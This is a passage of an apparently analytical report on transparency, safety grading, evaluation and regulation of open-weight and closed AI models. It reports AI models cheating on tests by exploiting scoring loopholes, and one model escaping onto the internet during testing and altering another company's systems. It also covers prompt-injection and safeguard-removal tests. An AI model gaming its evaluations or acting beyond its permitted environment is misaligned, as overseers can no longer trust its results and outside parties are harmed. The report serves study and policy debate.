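Some of the decline is real. In 2024 AI21 Labs disclosed its training compute (6 × 10²³ FLOP), energy use and carbon emissions, but in 2025 it disclosed none of them. Wan and colleagues list six companies whose scores fell, by between 2 points (Amazon) and 37 points (Mistral). Stricter indicators can explain a small drop across all companies much better than Mistral's loss of more than two-thirds of its score.

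### Public and non-profit developers

The Transparency Index covers only companies, so it leaves out the universities and non-profits that publish most about their models. *MÖVE* (2026), a set of tests for language models in the German public sector, includes one such developer. It rates the documentation of 39 models on 21 questions based on the EU AI Act's requirements, with a maximum score of 42.

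The Swiss public consortium's Apertus 70B came first with 38. The smaller Apertus 8B was second with 32, and eight models, including both gpt-oss models and several from Google and Meta, shared third place with 31. The average was 26.9. A model derived from Mistral's Mixtral came last with 18.

Apertus had an advantage because its developers designed it with the AI Act in mind, and the questions came from that law. Still, a publicly funded project documented a 70-billion-parameter model better than much richer companies documented theirs. Apertus's lead over the other open-weight models suggests that publishing weights is a small part of good documentation.

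### RAND's review of open-weight evaluations

Published test results are less useful if the tests don't match how people will use the model. Users can remove an open-weight model's safeguards, so its developer also needs to test what the model can do without them.

Writing for the research organisation RAND, Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) argue in *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches* that most evaluation practices were designed for closed models and overlook the risks specific to open weights. They propose four practices, PE1 to PE4, that account for these risks, and review how developers evaluated 37 families of open-weight models released between the start of 2025 and April 2026.

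Only one of the 37 families met all four practices, and most met none. The reviewers had just proposed these practices as a standard, so the low scores partly reflect how new it is. Some developers may also have run suitable tests without publishing them. The review didn't cover closed models, so it can't show that open-weight developers test less carefully than closed-model developers.

An earlier paper by Casper and colleagues similarly found that most technical reports on leading open-weight models contain no results from tampering tests, in which evaluators try to undo a model's safeguards. The report on OpenAI's gpt-oss was an exception. Stephen Casper is an author of both papers, so they aren't fully independent.

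### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns to reduce extreme risks from technology, grades companies on their safety practices as well as on what they disclose. Its *AI Safety Index* (2026) covers nine companies and 37 indicators in six areas. The Institute collected public documents and benchmark results up to 3 June 2026 and sent each company a survey. Seven experts then gave every company a grade from A to F in each area, deciding for themselves how much weight to give each indicator. The published grades are averages, and each expert's own grades are confidential, so readers can't see how much the experts disagreed.

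The table gives the overall grades and scores (an A is worth 4.0), along with the grades for two of the six areas.

| Company | Overall | Risk assessment | Information sharing | Answered the survey |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ (2.66) | C+ | B+ | Yes |
| OpenAI | C (2.28) | C+ | B- | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | C (2.01) | C+ | B- | Yes |
| Meta | D+ (1.32) | D+ | D+ | Yes |
| Z.ai | D- (0.88) | F | D | Yes |
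| Alibaba Cloud | D- (0.87) | F | D | No |
| xAI | F (0.65) | D- | D | No |
| DeepSeek | F (0.47) | F | D- | No |
| Mistral | F (0.33) | F | D- | No |

This was still the latest edition on 2 December 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's home page.

The three highest-graded companies keep the weights of their flagship models private. Z.ai, Alibaba, DeepSeek and Mistral, which are known for open weights, averaged 0.64. But xAI, which keeps its main model closed, scored almost exactly the same. The Index also leaves out IBM and AI21 Labs, the open developers that did best on transparency.

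#### Whether the grades are fair to open-weight companies

According to NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns*, Mistral told the news agency AFP that the Index doesn't suit its approach to developing models. Mistral has a point about some indicators, such as the one that rates how well a company protects its safeguards from fine-tuning. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Protecting Safeguards from Fine tuning* (2025) reports that Meta had released all the weights of Llama 4 Maverick without tamper-resistant safeguards, and that some closed companies protect their frontier weights. A company that publishes its weights can hardly do well on this indicator with current methods.

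Another indicator covers watermarks, hidden signals that identify text or images as AI-generated. The developer of a closed model can add them on its own servers. Tse and colleagues explain that people who run an open-weight model can leave watermarks out, and can fine-tune the model to remove any built into its weights.

These indicators measure real risks, but they are only two of the 37. A company that releases open weights can still publish a safety framework, protect whistleblowers and answer a survey. Mistral didn't answer, although the Institute's president, Max Tegmark, told AFP that his staff had contacted it "many, many times". Answering the survey is one of the ten indicators for information sharing, so a company that doesn't answer loses credit for that and for anything it could have disclosed in its answers.

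The Index's reviewers criticised Z.ai for having no safety framework. In November 2026, after the Index came out, Z.ai released the framework for open-weight models that it had written with Concordia AI. The framework gives guidance to open-weight developers in general. It leaves out the risk of losing control of AI, because Tse and colleagues found no substantial evidence that open release makes this risk worse. When they grade Z.ai, the next reviewers will have to decide how far the framework commits the company to anything.

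### Disclosure, judgement and safety

A high score on either index doesn't mean that a company's models are safe. Suppose one company reports that its model gives dangerous advice in 5% of tests, while another publishes nothing but has a model that does so in 0.1% of tests. The first company would score higher on the Transparency Index even though its model is less safe.

The AI Safety Index comes closer to measuring safety, because it includes several safety benchmarks. But most of its indicators concern a company's policies, research and public positions, and the final grades depend on what the reviewers consider important. One area of the Index, "existential safety", covers plans for controlling AI far more capable than today's. Someone more worried about chatbots giving bad medical advice could rank the companies differently from the same evidence.

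Tests of the models can rank the companies differently from their grades. In December 2026 the safety company Gray Swan launched a tracker of independent test results, described in iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*. One of its tests measures how often a model cheats by exploiting a loophole in the scoring instead of doing the task. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated 0.8% of the time and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 4.1%, which fits their companies' grades. But Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated more often than xAI's Grok 4.7 (62.8% against 50.9%), even though Google DeepMind has the third-best grade and xAI's is much lower.

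Google did best on another test, in which attackers hide malicious instructions in material the model processes. Attackers succeeded against its Gemini 4 Argon within 15 attempts 2.3% of the time, compared with 94.3% for Nvidia's open-weight Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. Open-weight models were generally easier to manipulate than closed ones. Gray Swan developed some of its new benchmarks with Nvidia, but says it funds its public evaluations independently, and Nvidia's poor result gives no sign of favouritism.

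Published test scores can also make models look more alike than they are. Ubicloud, a cloud company, compared four models on well-known safety benchmarks and found Kimi and Nemotron within 1.4 points of Claude. Three of the four refused 96–99% of the harmful requests in one benchmark. Because these tests are public, a 98% refusal rate in a system card is weak evidence of how the model will handle an attack its developer hasn't seen. Ubicloud may have a commercial interest in open-weight models, but it warned its readers against relying on the headline scores alone.

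### A closed and an open-weight developer's documents compared

Access to a model partly determines what readers can do with its safety document. Anthropic's risk report of August 2026 and OpenAI's documents for gpt-oss are unusually detailed, and both companies let outsiders review their work. The risk report covers Anthropic's models together and serves a different purpose from a system card for a single model. The table therefore compares the report's discussion of AI speeding up AI research with OpenAI's work on misuse of gpt-oss.

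| | Anthropic's risk report (closed models) | OpenAI's gpt-oss documents (open-weight model) |
|---|---|---|
| Question | How much is AI speeding up Anthropic's research? | How dangerous could an attacker make the model? |
| Main evidence | Internal measures of research speed | Tests of a version that OpenAI trained to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking |
| Published answer | Significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2" | Less capable than OpenAI's closed o3 model |
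| Outside reviewers | METR | METR, SecureBio and Daniel Kang |
| What only reviewers saw | A private version with a less certain estimate | An early draft and unpublished details of the data and methods |
| Result of the review | METR published its own assessment and criticised the wording | OpenAI acted on 11 of 22 recommendations |
| Can others repeat the work? | No, because they would need Anthropic's records | Partly, by fine-tuning the public weights |

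*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI tested gpt-oss by training it to be more dangerous. For biology, OpenAI used reinforcement learning to train the model on tasks related to creating biological threats, with access to web browsing. For cybersecurity, it trained the model to write and run code in hacking competitions. It then compared the modified gpt-oss with other open and closed models. The modified gpt-oss did worse than o3, which OpenAI had already placed below its "High" risk level in both fields. In biology, it was at most slightly more capable than existing open-weight models.

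A laboratory that doubts this conclusion can download gpt-oss, train it on better data and publish a higher score if it gets one. It can't check Anthropic's estimate this way because Anthropic doesn't release its models' weights.

The documents for gpt-oss leave gaps too. METR (2025) notes that the fine-tuning experiments covered two of the three kinds of risk that OpenAI tracks. The experiments left out the third, AI that improves itself, which is close to the subject of Anthropic's report. METR didn't assess the model's abilities as a whole or judge whether OpenAI should release the weights.

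OpenAI is also far from a typical open-weight developer. It sells access to closed models and already had a safety framework, staff and outside reviewers before it published gpt-oss. The contrast in the table therefore shows how open weights can make a good safety document easier to check, but most open-weight developers publish much less that outsiders could check.

### Who can supply which information

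Hosts and download platforms could fill some of the gaps developers leave. Ubicloud's comparison is an example of a host publishing its own tests. Platforms have a harder task because they carry so many models. Casper and colleagues point out that Hugging Face already struggles to find and remove models that break its rules, and that tampering tests are expensive because each model must be trained further. A platform could require a short safety document with every upload, but it couldn't afford to verify every document.

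The table shows the safety information that each kind of organization can supply if it is willing. "Host" means a company that runs a model it didn't develop.

| Body | What it can supply | What it usually can't supply | How outsiders can check |
|---|---|---|---|
| API-only company | Tests before release, training data and compute, performance of its filters, records of use and misuse | Use of the model after customers build it into their own products, except for what requests reveal | Tests through the API, and special access for anything internal |
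| Open-weight company | Tests before release, including tests after hostile fine-tuning; training data and compute; use of its own service | Use of downloaded copies and most private modifications | Repeating tests on the weights, but not checking undisclosed training data |
| University or non-profit developer | Weights, training data, training code and a full account of its decisions | Evidence about the largest models, and usually about large-scale use | Searching the data, repeating tests and retraining small versions |
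| Host | The exact version it runs, its filters and instructions, its logs, and its own test results | How the developer trained the model or why it considered the model safe | Comparing the service with an authentic copy if the weights are public |
| External evaluator | Independent results, criticism of the developer's methods, and a list of what it could not see or publish | Anything the developer withholds, unless the weights or data are public | Repeating the tests if the model is open-weight, or comparing evaluators if it is closed |

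## Which laws and government reviews reach each form of release

Most laws on frontier AI apply to a developer because of its training compute, its revenue or the public it serves, whether or not it publishes weights. The main exception is the United States' voluntary review of new models, which officials reportedly designed for closed models only.

Alder and Birch are two invented American companies, used here to compare the rules. Each has trained a model with 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP and earns 600 million dollars a year. Alder offers its model only through an API, while Birch publishes its model's weights under the permissive MIT licence. Both models are available in Europe, California and New York.

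### The EU's AI Act

Article 53 of the AI Act gives providers of general-purpose models four basic duties:

- keep technical documentation on how they trained and tested the model, and give it to the authorities on request
- tell companies that build on the model what it can and can't do
- have a policy for complying with copyright law
- publish a summary of the training content

Free and open-source models are exempt from the first two duties but not the last two. An open-weight developer therefore has to publish a summary of its training data, which gives outsiders information they can't get from the weights. The summary covers the main datasets and the most heavily used web domains, so outsiders learn less from it than they would from the data itself.

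Under the European Commission's guidelines of July 2025, a model counts as open-source only if its licence lets anyone use, modify and redistribute it without paying. A licence that requires some commercial users to sign a separate agreement doesn't qualify. Kimi K3's licence has a condition of this kind, so K3 probably falls outside the exemption. Birch's MIT licence qualifies.

But the exemption doesn't apply to models with systemic risk, which the Act presumes when training takes more than 10²⁵ FLOP. Alder and Birch each used 20 times that much. Unless they can persuade the Commission that their models are less capable than the compute suggests, both must provide the full documentation, test their models (including with simulated attacks), reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against cyberattack. If each had used 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP instead, only Birch would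 be exempt from the documentation duties.

#### Evaluator access under the Code of Practice

The EU's Code of Practice is a voluntary way to show compliance. Companies that sign its safety chapter agree to have independent evaluators test a model with systemic risk, in addition to testing it themselves. They can skip the independent tests if the model is at least as safe as one already assessed, or if they searched early and found no qualified evaluator. Charnock and colleagues' access levels, AL1 to AL3, are one attempt to define how much access those evaluators need.

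Signatories also agree to give independent evaluators free access, after release, to the most capable version of the model, its written reasoning, and the version with the fewest safeguards. Under the Code, publishing the weights is one way to provide access, so Birch has already met part of this commitment. If Birch has an unpublished helpful-only version, it would need to arrange access to that separately.

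The Code includes a limited version of the safe harbour that researchers have asked for. Signatories promise not to retaliate, legally or technically, against evaluators who follow conditions such as responsible disclosure. But the promise covers only evaluators the companies choose using their own published criteria, so a student with an ordinary account may get no protection.

Two of the Code's commitments depend on the form of release. One requires safeguards to withstand attacks in a way that suits how the developer distributes the model, which for Birch means accounting for hostile fine-tuning. The other, to protect weights from theft, ends once the developer makes them public.

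Meta declined to sign the Code in 2025. A company that doesn't sign has the same duties under the Act and must show in some other way that it meets them.

#### The Commission's powers

The Commission has been able to enforce these rules since 2 August 2026, although models released before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. It can demand documents and information. If those aren't enough, or if it is investigating a systemic risk, it can test a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. The provider must then give access through an API or other technical means, which can include source code. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher.

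The Commission could download Birch's weights without permission, but it would need its legal powers to see Birch's training data or internal reports. It would also need those powers for any access to Alder beyond the ordinary API.

The Commission can also order a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. Alder could obey within hours. Birch could delete its files and shut down its own API, but it couldn't recall copies people had already downloaded.

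These rules mostly don't apply to people who modify a model. Under the guidelines, someone who changes a model becomes its provider only if the change uses more than about a third of the original training compute. For Birch's model, that is roughly 6.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and removing safeguards takes a tiny fraction of that. So someone who uploads an "uncensored" version of the model would not normally take on a provider's duties, though other laws might still apply.

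### California and New York

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers developers that train a model using more than 10²⁶ FLOP. All of them must publish a short report with each new frontier model, including the model's intended uses and any restrictions on its use. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, summarise their risk assessments, and disclose the extent to which outside evaluators took part.

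Developers must report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. If someone is in imminent danger, they must alert an authority within 24 hours. Large developers also send the office regular summaries of the risks from models they use internally. The law protects whistleblowers, and the attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

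Publishing weights doesn't exempt a developer from SB 53, which defines deployment as making a model available to others for use, modification or copying. That definition covers downloads as well as API access. The developer's framework must explain how it secures unreleased weights, so Birch has less to report about weight security after publishing its weights.

The revenue threshold could still favour open-weight developers. If other hosts started selling Birch's model more cheaply and Birch's revenue fell to 400 million dollars, Birch would no longer have the heavier duties, even though its model would be just as capable and harder to control.

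New York's RAISE Act, as amended in 2026, takes effect on 1 January 2027 and follows California's law closely. It requires large developers to report safety incidents within 72 hours and creates an oversight office in the Department of Financial Services. Penalties can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

Neither state requires developers to let officials or outside auditors test a model. An auditor still needs Alder's permission to check what Alder reports, but anyone can repeat Birch's tests on the published weights.

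### China

China's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, in force since August 2023, cover organisations that offer generative AI to the public in mainland China, including through an API. They have no compute threshold. Providers whose services could influence public opinion must pass a security assessment and file details of their algorithms with the authorities. Much of this control concerns political content as well as safety.

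Officials can inspect a provider and require it to explain the sources, scale and types of its training data, how it labelled the data, and how its algorithms work, but outsiders don't get the same information.

The Measures have no separate rule for publishing weights, and they exclude organisations that develop the technology without offering a service to the Chinese public. Moonshot is a provider when it runs its Kimi app, but uploading weights for foreign developers is much harder to classify as a public service in China. If a company in Hangzhou built a public chatbot on Birch's weights, that company would have to deal with the regulators.

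| Rules | Alder (API-only) | Birch (open-weight) | Access for officials or auditors |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Documentation, testing, incident reports, training summary | The same, because its model exceeds 10²⁵ FLOP | Commission can demand documents and test the model; Code adds outside evaluators |
| California's SB 53 | Safety framework, reports on models and incidents | The same | Officials receive reports; no duty to allow tests |
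| New York's RAISE Act, from 2027 | Similar duties, with faster incident reports | The same | Officials receive reports; no duty to allow tests |
| China's 2023 Measures | Covered if it serves the Chinese public | Covered for its own public service in China, not clearly for publishing weights | Officials can inspect and demand details of data and algorithms |

### The voluntary US review

The US federal government has no comparable statute. On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order to set up a voluntary review of new models. According to McDermott's *New executive order shifts US AI policy toward national security* (2026), the order gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency 60 days to develop a classified test of models' cyber abilities. They also had to set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier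 model".

Developers of covered models can give the government access to them for up to 30 days before release. Trump's AI order rules out using the framework to create mandatory licensing or preclearance, according to TechTarget's *Trump AI order targets frontier model prerelease review* (2026). In practice, companies may feel less free to refuse. Ramkumar reported in The Wall Street Journal's *White House AI Guidelines Exempt U.S. Open Models From Government Review* (2026) that industry executives considered it risky to skip the review, especially if someone found a safety problem later.

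#### Whose models are exempt

Officials showed the finished framework to companies on 4 August but didn't publish it, so its scope is known only from people who attended or heard about the meetings. Their accounts differ on which open models are exempt. Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026) reports that a covered model must be closed-source, have state-of-the-art capabilities and pose national security risks, and that open models in general are excluded. Ramkumar describes the exemption as covering open models made by US companies, as does Hess's *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review* (2026).

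Ramkumar also reports that only makers of closed US models would be asked to submit them, so Birch's model and Kimi K3 are outside the review under either account. A voluntary process would have had little effect on Chinese developers anyway. Joseph Hoefer, an AI specialist at the lobbying firm Monument Advocacy, told Axios that it "was never going to be the right tool for Kimi K3 or Qwen". Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) adds that the administration was considering other measures against Chinese models.

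Even developers of closed models couldn't be certain whether the framework covered them, because it doesn't clearly define "state-of-the-art". Ramkumar's sources expected it to affect OpenAI, Anthropic and Google but thought it might not affect SpaceX and Meta. Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) reports that open-weight companies were unsure whether they could voluntarily submit a model.

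The exclusion may be temporary. At the August meeting, officials said they were considering adding open-weight models (Mitchell, 2026, *Trump Admin Considering Expanding AI Framework to Open Models*). On 12 August, WIRED reported a firmer plan to include them once they match the leading closed models. PYMNTS's *White House AI Testing Shift Could Put Open Models in Risk File* (2026) calls this a reversal, or at least a softening, of the earlier position.

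According to *Белый дом готовит проверки открытых ИИ-моделей до релиза* (2026), from the Russian technology site iXBT, the benchmark for inclusion would be models such as Anthropic's Mythos class and OpenAI's GPT-5.6. But the White House had published no revised text, thresholds or list of models, so developers had no new duty, and the reported plan alone isn't enough to treat open-weight models as covered. The original framework was still unpublished on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

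#### A review that outsiders can't check

Secrecy limits how much the review can reassure the public. Homeland Security News Wire's *The White House's Secret AI Testing Framework Threatens Trust and Innovation* points out that outsiders can't judge the criteria or the evaluators' competence. They won't know what criteria Alder's model met if it passes, and both Alder's critics and its supporters can suspect favouritism if it fails.

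The government has a reasonable case for keeping the test questions secret, since the questions could help attackers, and developers could train models to pass the tests. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a think tank, accepted that argument but told Mitchell there was "no good reason to hide how the program works". Officials defended the secrecy partly by saying the framework was still changing. That is a weak reason not to publish it, since they could update a published version as often as needed.

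Open-source developers were mostly absent from the preview, according to *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026). Smaller developers also complain that if the government later adds open-weight models, the largest closed developers will have had months to learn how the process works.

Outsiders have also lost one of their best sources of independent results. CAISI, which had published tests of Chinese models, has stopped publishing its research, according to the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026). It has been renamed CAISSI and has no permanent leader. Its budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's.

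### What the White House accord adds

The accord that six companies signed on 29 September includes Meta and Nvidia, which both publish weights, and in that respect it goes beyond the review. Amazon and the Chinese developers did not sign.

Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes a one-page accord with four layers of control. Each company promises internal controls on its models, a team to check that the controls work, an independent external auditor or evaluator, and an independent committee to oversee the process. The controls cover cybersecurity, biological and chemical threats, and attempts by models to access systems they shouldn't.

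In early December the companies agreed on a timetable with the government. They will set up the teams and hire the auditors by the end of 2026, and the committee assessing compliance should meet by 31 January 2027, according to iDNES.cz's *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* (2026). Outsiders can check whether these dates are met, but they still can't check whether an auditor will see raw test results, interview staff or publish anything.

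The accord is voluntary, but it could acquire some legal weight. Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026) explains that such commitments can shape what people expect of a reasonable company, even one that didn't sign. If someone sued Birch over a dangerous release, they could point out that Birch's competitors had hired auditors and Birch had not.

The administration may go further. Scott Kupor, vice chair of the government's new Super Intelligence Force, suggested that auditors could report to company boards while officials verify compliance and pursue enforcement. MeriTalk's *White House AI Task Force Weighs Safety, US Competitiveness* reports that he also pointed to existing product liability law. These ideas were still under discussion in October and had not become rules.

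### The dispute over open weights

Much of the argument over the US review took place before officials finished it. On 24 July a large group of technology companies published a letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (Microsoft, 2026), urging the government to avoid "premature restrictions on open models". Nvidia, Meta, Amazon and Mistral signed it, as did Google and OpenAI, whose main models are closed, but Anthropic did not.

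The letter concedes that open weights carry "real and distinct risks", because developers lose control and modified versions are hard to trace. Its central safety argument is that defenders need models as capable as those that attackers use. Hugging Face's response to the July attack is a good example. A closed model had refused to analyse the more than 17,000 attacker actions. The security team then used an open model to reconstruct the break-in within hours and kept sensitive evidence inside the company, according to Townhall's *America Won't Win the AI Race by Closing Itself Off* (2026).

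Verified defenders can get special access to closed models, as they do with Anthropic's Mythos, but a company under attack may not have time to apply and may not want to send evidence to a third party. The case for letting defenders have open models is therefore strong. That doesn't justify making every new capability public immediately, since attackers would get it on the same day.

The letter also argues that closed models can fail in ways outsiders can't detect, and that relying on a few providers creates single points of failure. OpenAI's and Anthropic's 2026 incidents support the first point. But both companies could stop or change the models involved, which no one can do for every copy of an open-weight model.

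#### The case for equal testing

Mark MacCarthy, who teaches technology policy at Georgetown University, wants the government to test open and closed models alike. His example in *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* (MacCarthy, 2026) is Meta, whose closed model Muse Spark 1.1 got onto the internet during cybersecurity testing because of an outside tester's mistake and altered another company's systems. Meta planned to publish the weights of version 1.2, and MacCarthy thinks that business decision is no reason to test the new version less carefully.

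Critics usually object that testing an open model is pointless because people can remove its safeguards. Andrew Yoon of the nonprofit CivAI asked a Chinese model without safeguards how to make poliovirus and start a pandemic, and it answered, though the answer may not have been correct or usable. MacCarthy responds that people can also remove safeguards from closed models through fine-tuning or distillation.

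That reply understates the difference, since a closed developer can refuse harmful training data and ban accounts. A better reply is that a developer can test the model without its safeguards, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss. The test is useful because the developer can keep the weights private if that version is too dangerous.

The two sides are closer than the public argument suggests. MacCarthy calls a ban on open models "a terrible idea", and the industry letter supports "rigorous benchmarking and evaluation". They disagree mainly about what should happen after testing. MacCarthy wants to ban models that fail, while the letter favors protections tied to "real and demonstrated harms". Waiting for demonstrated harm works much better when a developer can still withdraw the model. But acting on predicted harm relies on tests that may be wrong, and a mistaken ban would deprive researchers, small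 companies and defenders of a useful model.

#### Anthropic's position

In a March 2024 policy paper, Anthropic said that most, and perhaps all, AI systems of the time were safe to release openly. It doubted that a culture of fully open release could be compatible with safety for future frontier models, and called for third-party testing of the most capable systems.

Critics can fairly reply that Anthropic sells only closed models and would benefit from limits on cheaper competitors. Nvidia has the opposite interest, because open models help it sell chips. These interests are good reasons to have someone other than these companies set the tests and thresholds, but they don't determine whether a particular model is safe to publish.

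#### Tiered release

Several proposals reject a strict choice between open and closed release. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) argues for a path between the two. *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, by the same authors, combines technical safeguards and new standards with preparing society for the remaining risks. Z.ai and Concordia AI's green, yellow and red zones are a more detailed version of the same approach.

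The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* proposes giving leading developers antitrust protection if they publish capable open-weight models on a regular schedule, after independent risk evaluations. Developers want this protection so they can cooperate against security threats and the copying of their models. The institute admits that the published models would have to be strong enough to compete with Chinese ones, safe enough to publish, and no threat to the developers' intellectual property. It thinks some models could meet all three conditions, but perhaps only a narrow range.

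All these proposals depend on the quality of the tests used to decide which models are safe to publish, and weights can still leak even if downloads are restricted.

#### The Chinese alternative

Opponents of restrictions warn that limits on American open models would send users to Chinese ones. According to an article in Just Security, shutting down American open-weight development probably wouldn't slow Chinese progress. Uren (2026) reports in *China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War* that 60% of the tokens American users sent through OpenRouter in August 2026 went to open-weight models, most of them Chinese. OpenRouter's customers aren't typical of AI users, and its figures don't count people who run models privately.

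MacCarthy would require the same safety tests of every model on the US market, foreign or domestic. He thinks this would also give the government more leverage in talks with China. Hedlin (2026), in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, would rather have the government fund American open-weight models as an alternative. It would commit tens of billions of dollars and pay only on delivery of models that meet set standards for performance and safety. He also argues that China would take US proposals more seriously if America had frontier open-weight models subject to the same limits.

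Hedlin's plan could make safer models more popular with ordinary businesses. It would have less effect on attackers, who can choose the most useful model available, wherever it comes from.

### Where enforcement can act

Tony Peng, a journalist quoted by MacCarthy, argues that a US ban on published weights would stop only legitimate companies and researchers, because copies spread worldwide within minutes. He is largely right about copies that people already have, but a government can still act at four other points.

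Regulating the developer is most effective, but only before release. A law could require Birch to test its model after hostile fine-tuning and keep the weights private if the results were bad enough. The EU's systemic-risk rules come closest to this, though they don't require approval before release. Governments outside China could not easily stop a developer in Beijing from uploading its weights.

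The US could order Hugging Face, a download platform, to remove a model, and most businesses would probably never look for it elsewhere. The Chinese platform ModelScope and file-sharing networks could still offer it. MacCarthy compares a model removed this way to other illegal goods on the dark web, which are available but unattractive to ordinary companies. Removing the model would reduce casual misuse and accidents far more than it would hinder a skilled criminal group.

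Cloud hosts matter most for models too large to run at home, and US law applies directly to those run by Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Axios reported that in 2025 the administration considered letting American companies host Chinese models only if they guaranteed the models' security and accepted liability for breaches. Such a rule could lead hosts to test the models they serve, but it could also lead them to drop every Chinese model, including harmless ones, because no test can rule out a hidden backdoor. It would not affect hosts abroad.

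Deployers are the easiest to find and already have legal duties to their customers. Uren reports that the food delivery company DoorDash told congressional investigators it treats a model's inputs and outputs as untrusted and checks model files against their hashes. A regulator could require banks or hospitals to take similar precautions whatever model they use. If the garden shop's assistant recommends a dangerous mixture of weedkillers, the shop is a known business that a customer can sue. Regulating deployers does not stop someone from running a model privately to plan a crime, although the crime itself is still illegal.

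While Alder keeps its weights private, the government can enforce the law against it at all these points, and a single order to Alder affects every user. For Birch's model, the government would need separate orders to platforms, hosts and deployers, and those orders would not cover every copy.

### What export controls can do

Export controls can quickly affect a hosted model. In June 2026, the Commerce Department required a licence to export Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 to any foreign person, even one inside the United States, according to *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026). The control was effective but extremely blunt, since Anthropic suspended both models for everyone.

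If Birch received the same order after publishing its weights, it could close its API and remove its downloads, but foreigners who already had copies could keep using the model. An order that came before publication would amount to a ban on open release, because Birch can't publish a file to the whole internet and keep it from foreigners.

In January 2025, the Biden administration issued a rule to control exports of advanced chips and the weights of some closed models. The rule excluded weights that anyone could download, as *The Open-Weight Paradox* describes. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the rule.

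Requiring downloaders to prove their identity would preserve some control but remove much of what makes open weights useful, according to an article in Just Security. The requirement would also do little about misuse by Americans, who don't need an export licence to use a model within the United States.

Export controls work better on physical goods and business relationships than on downloaded weights. Limits on advanced chips can make it harder for a foreign developer to train a large model, or for a foreign host to serve one to many customers. The Commerce Department has also considered putting Chinese developers on its Entity List, which restricts what American companies may supply to a listed firm. Listing Moonshot could hurt its business, but it would not disable copies of Kimi K3 that people have already downloaded. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has said that sanctions are "on the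 table", according to an article in Lawfare.

### The Open-Source AI Leadership Act

Congress has so far moved towards promoting American open models rather than restricting them. The Open-Source AI Leadership Act, sponsored by Representative Gabe Evans, would encourage their use and require regular public announcements about the risks of models from foreign adversaries. Congress advanced the bill on 1 September 2026, according to *Geopolitics can't give US the AI open-source ecosystem it seeks*, a column in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times that accuses the bill of double standards. The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026) describes the same two aims. Neither report describes the bill as law.

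The bill's reported aims do not include a testing requirement for American open-weight models. Public warnings about foreign models could help a company choose a model if officials publish evidence others can check. Without it, a warning would be hard to distinguish from trade policy, which is how Global Times already sees the bill.

On 2 December the Business Software Alliance, a trade group, urged Congress to preserve access to open-weight models, citing lower costs across many industries (Dille, 2026, *Trade group urges lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight AI models*).
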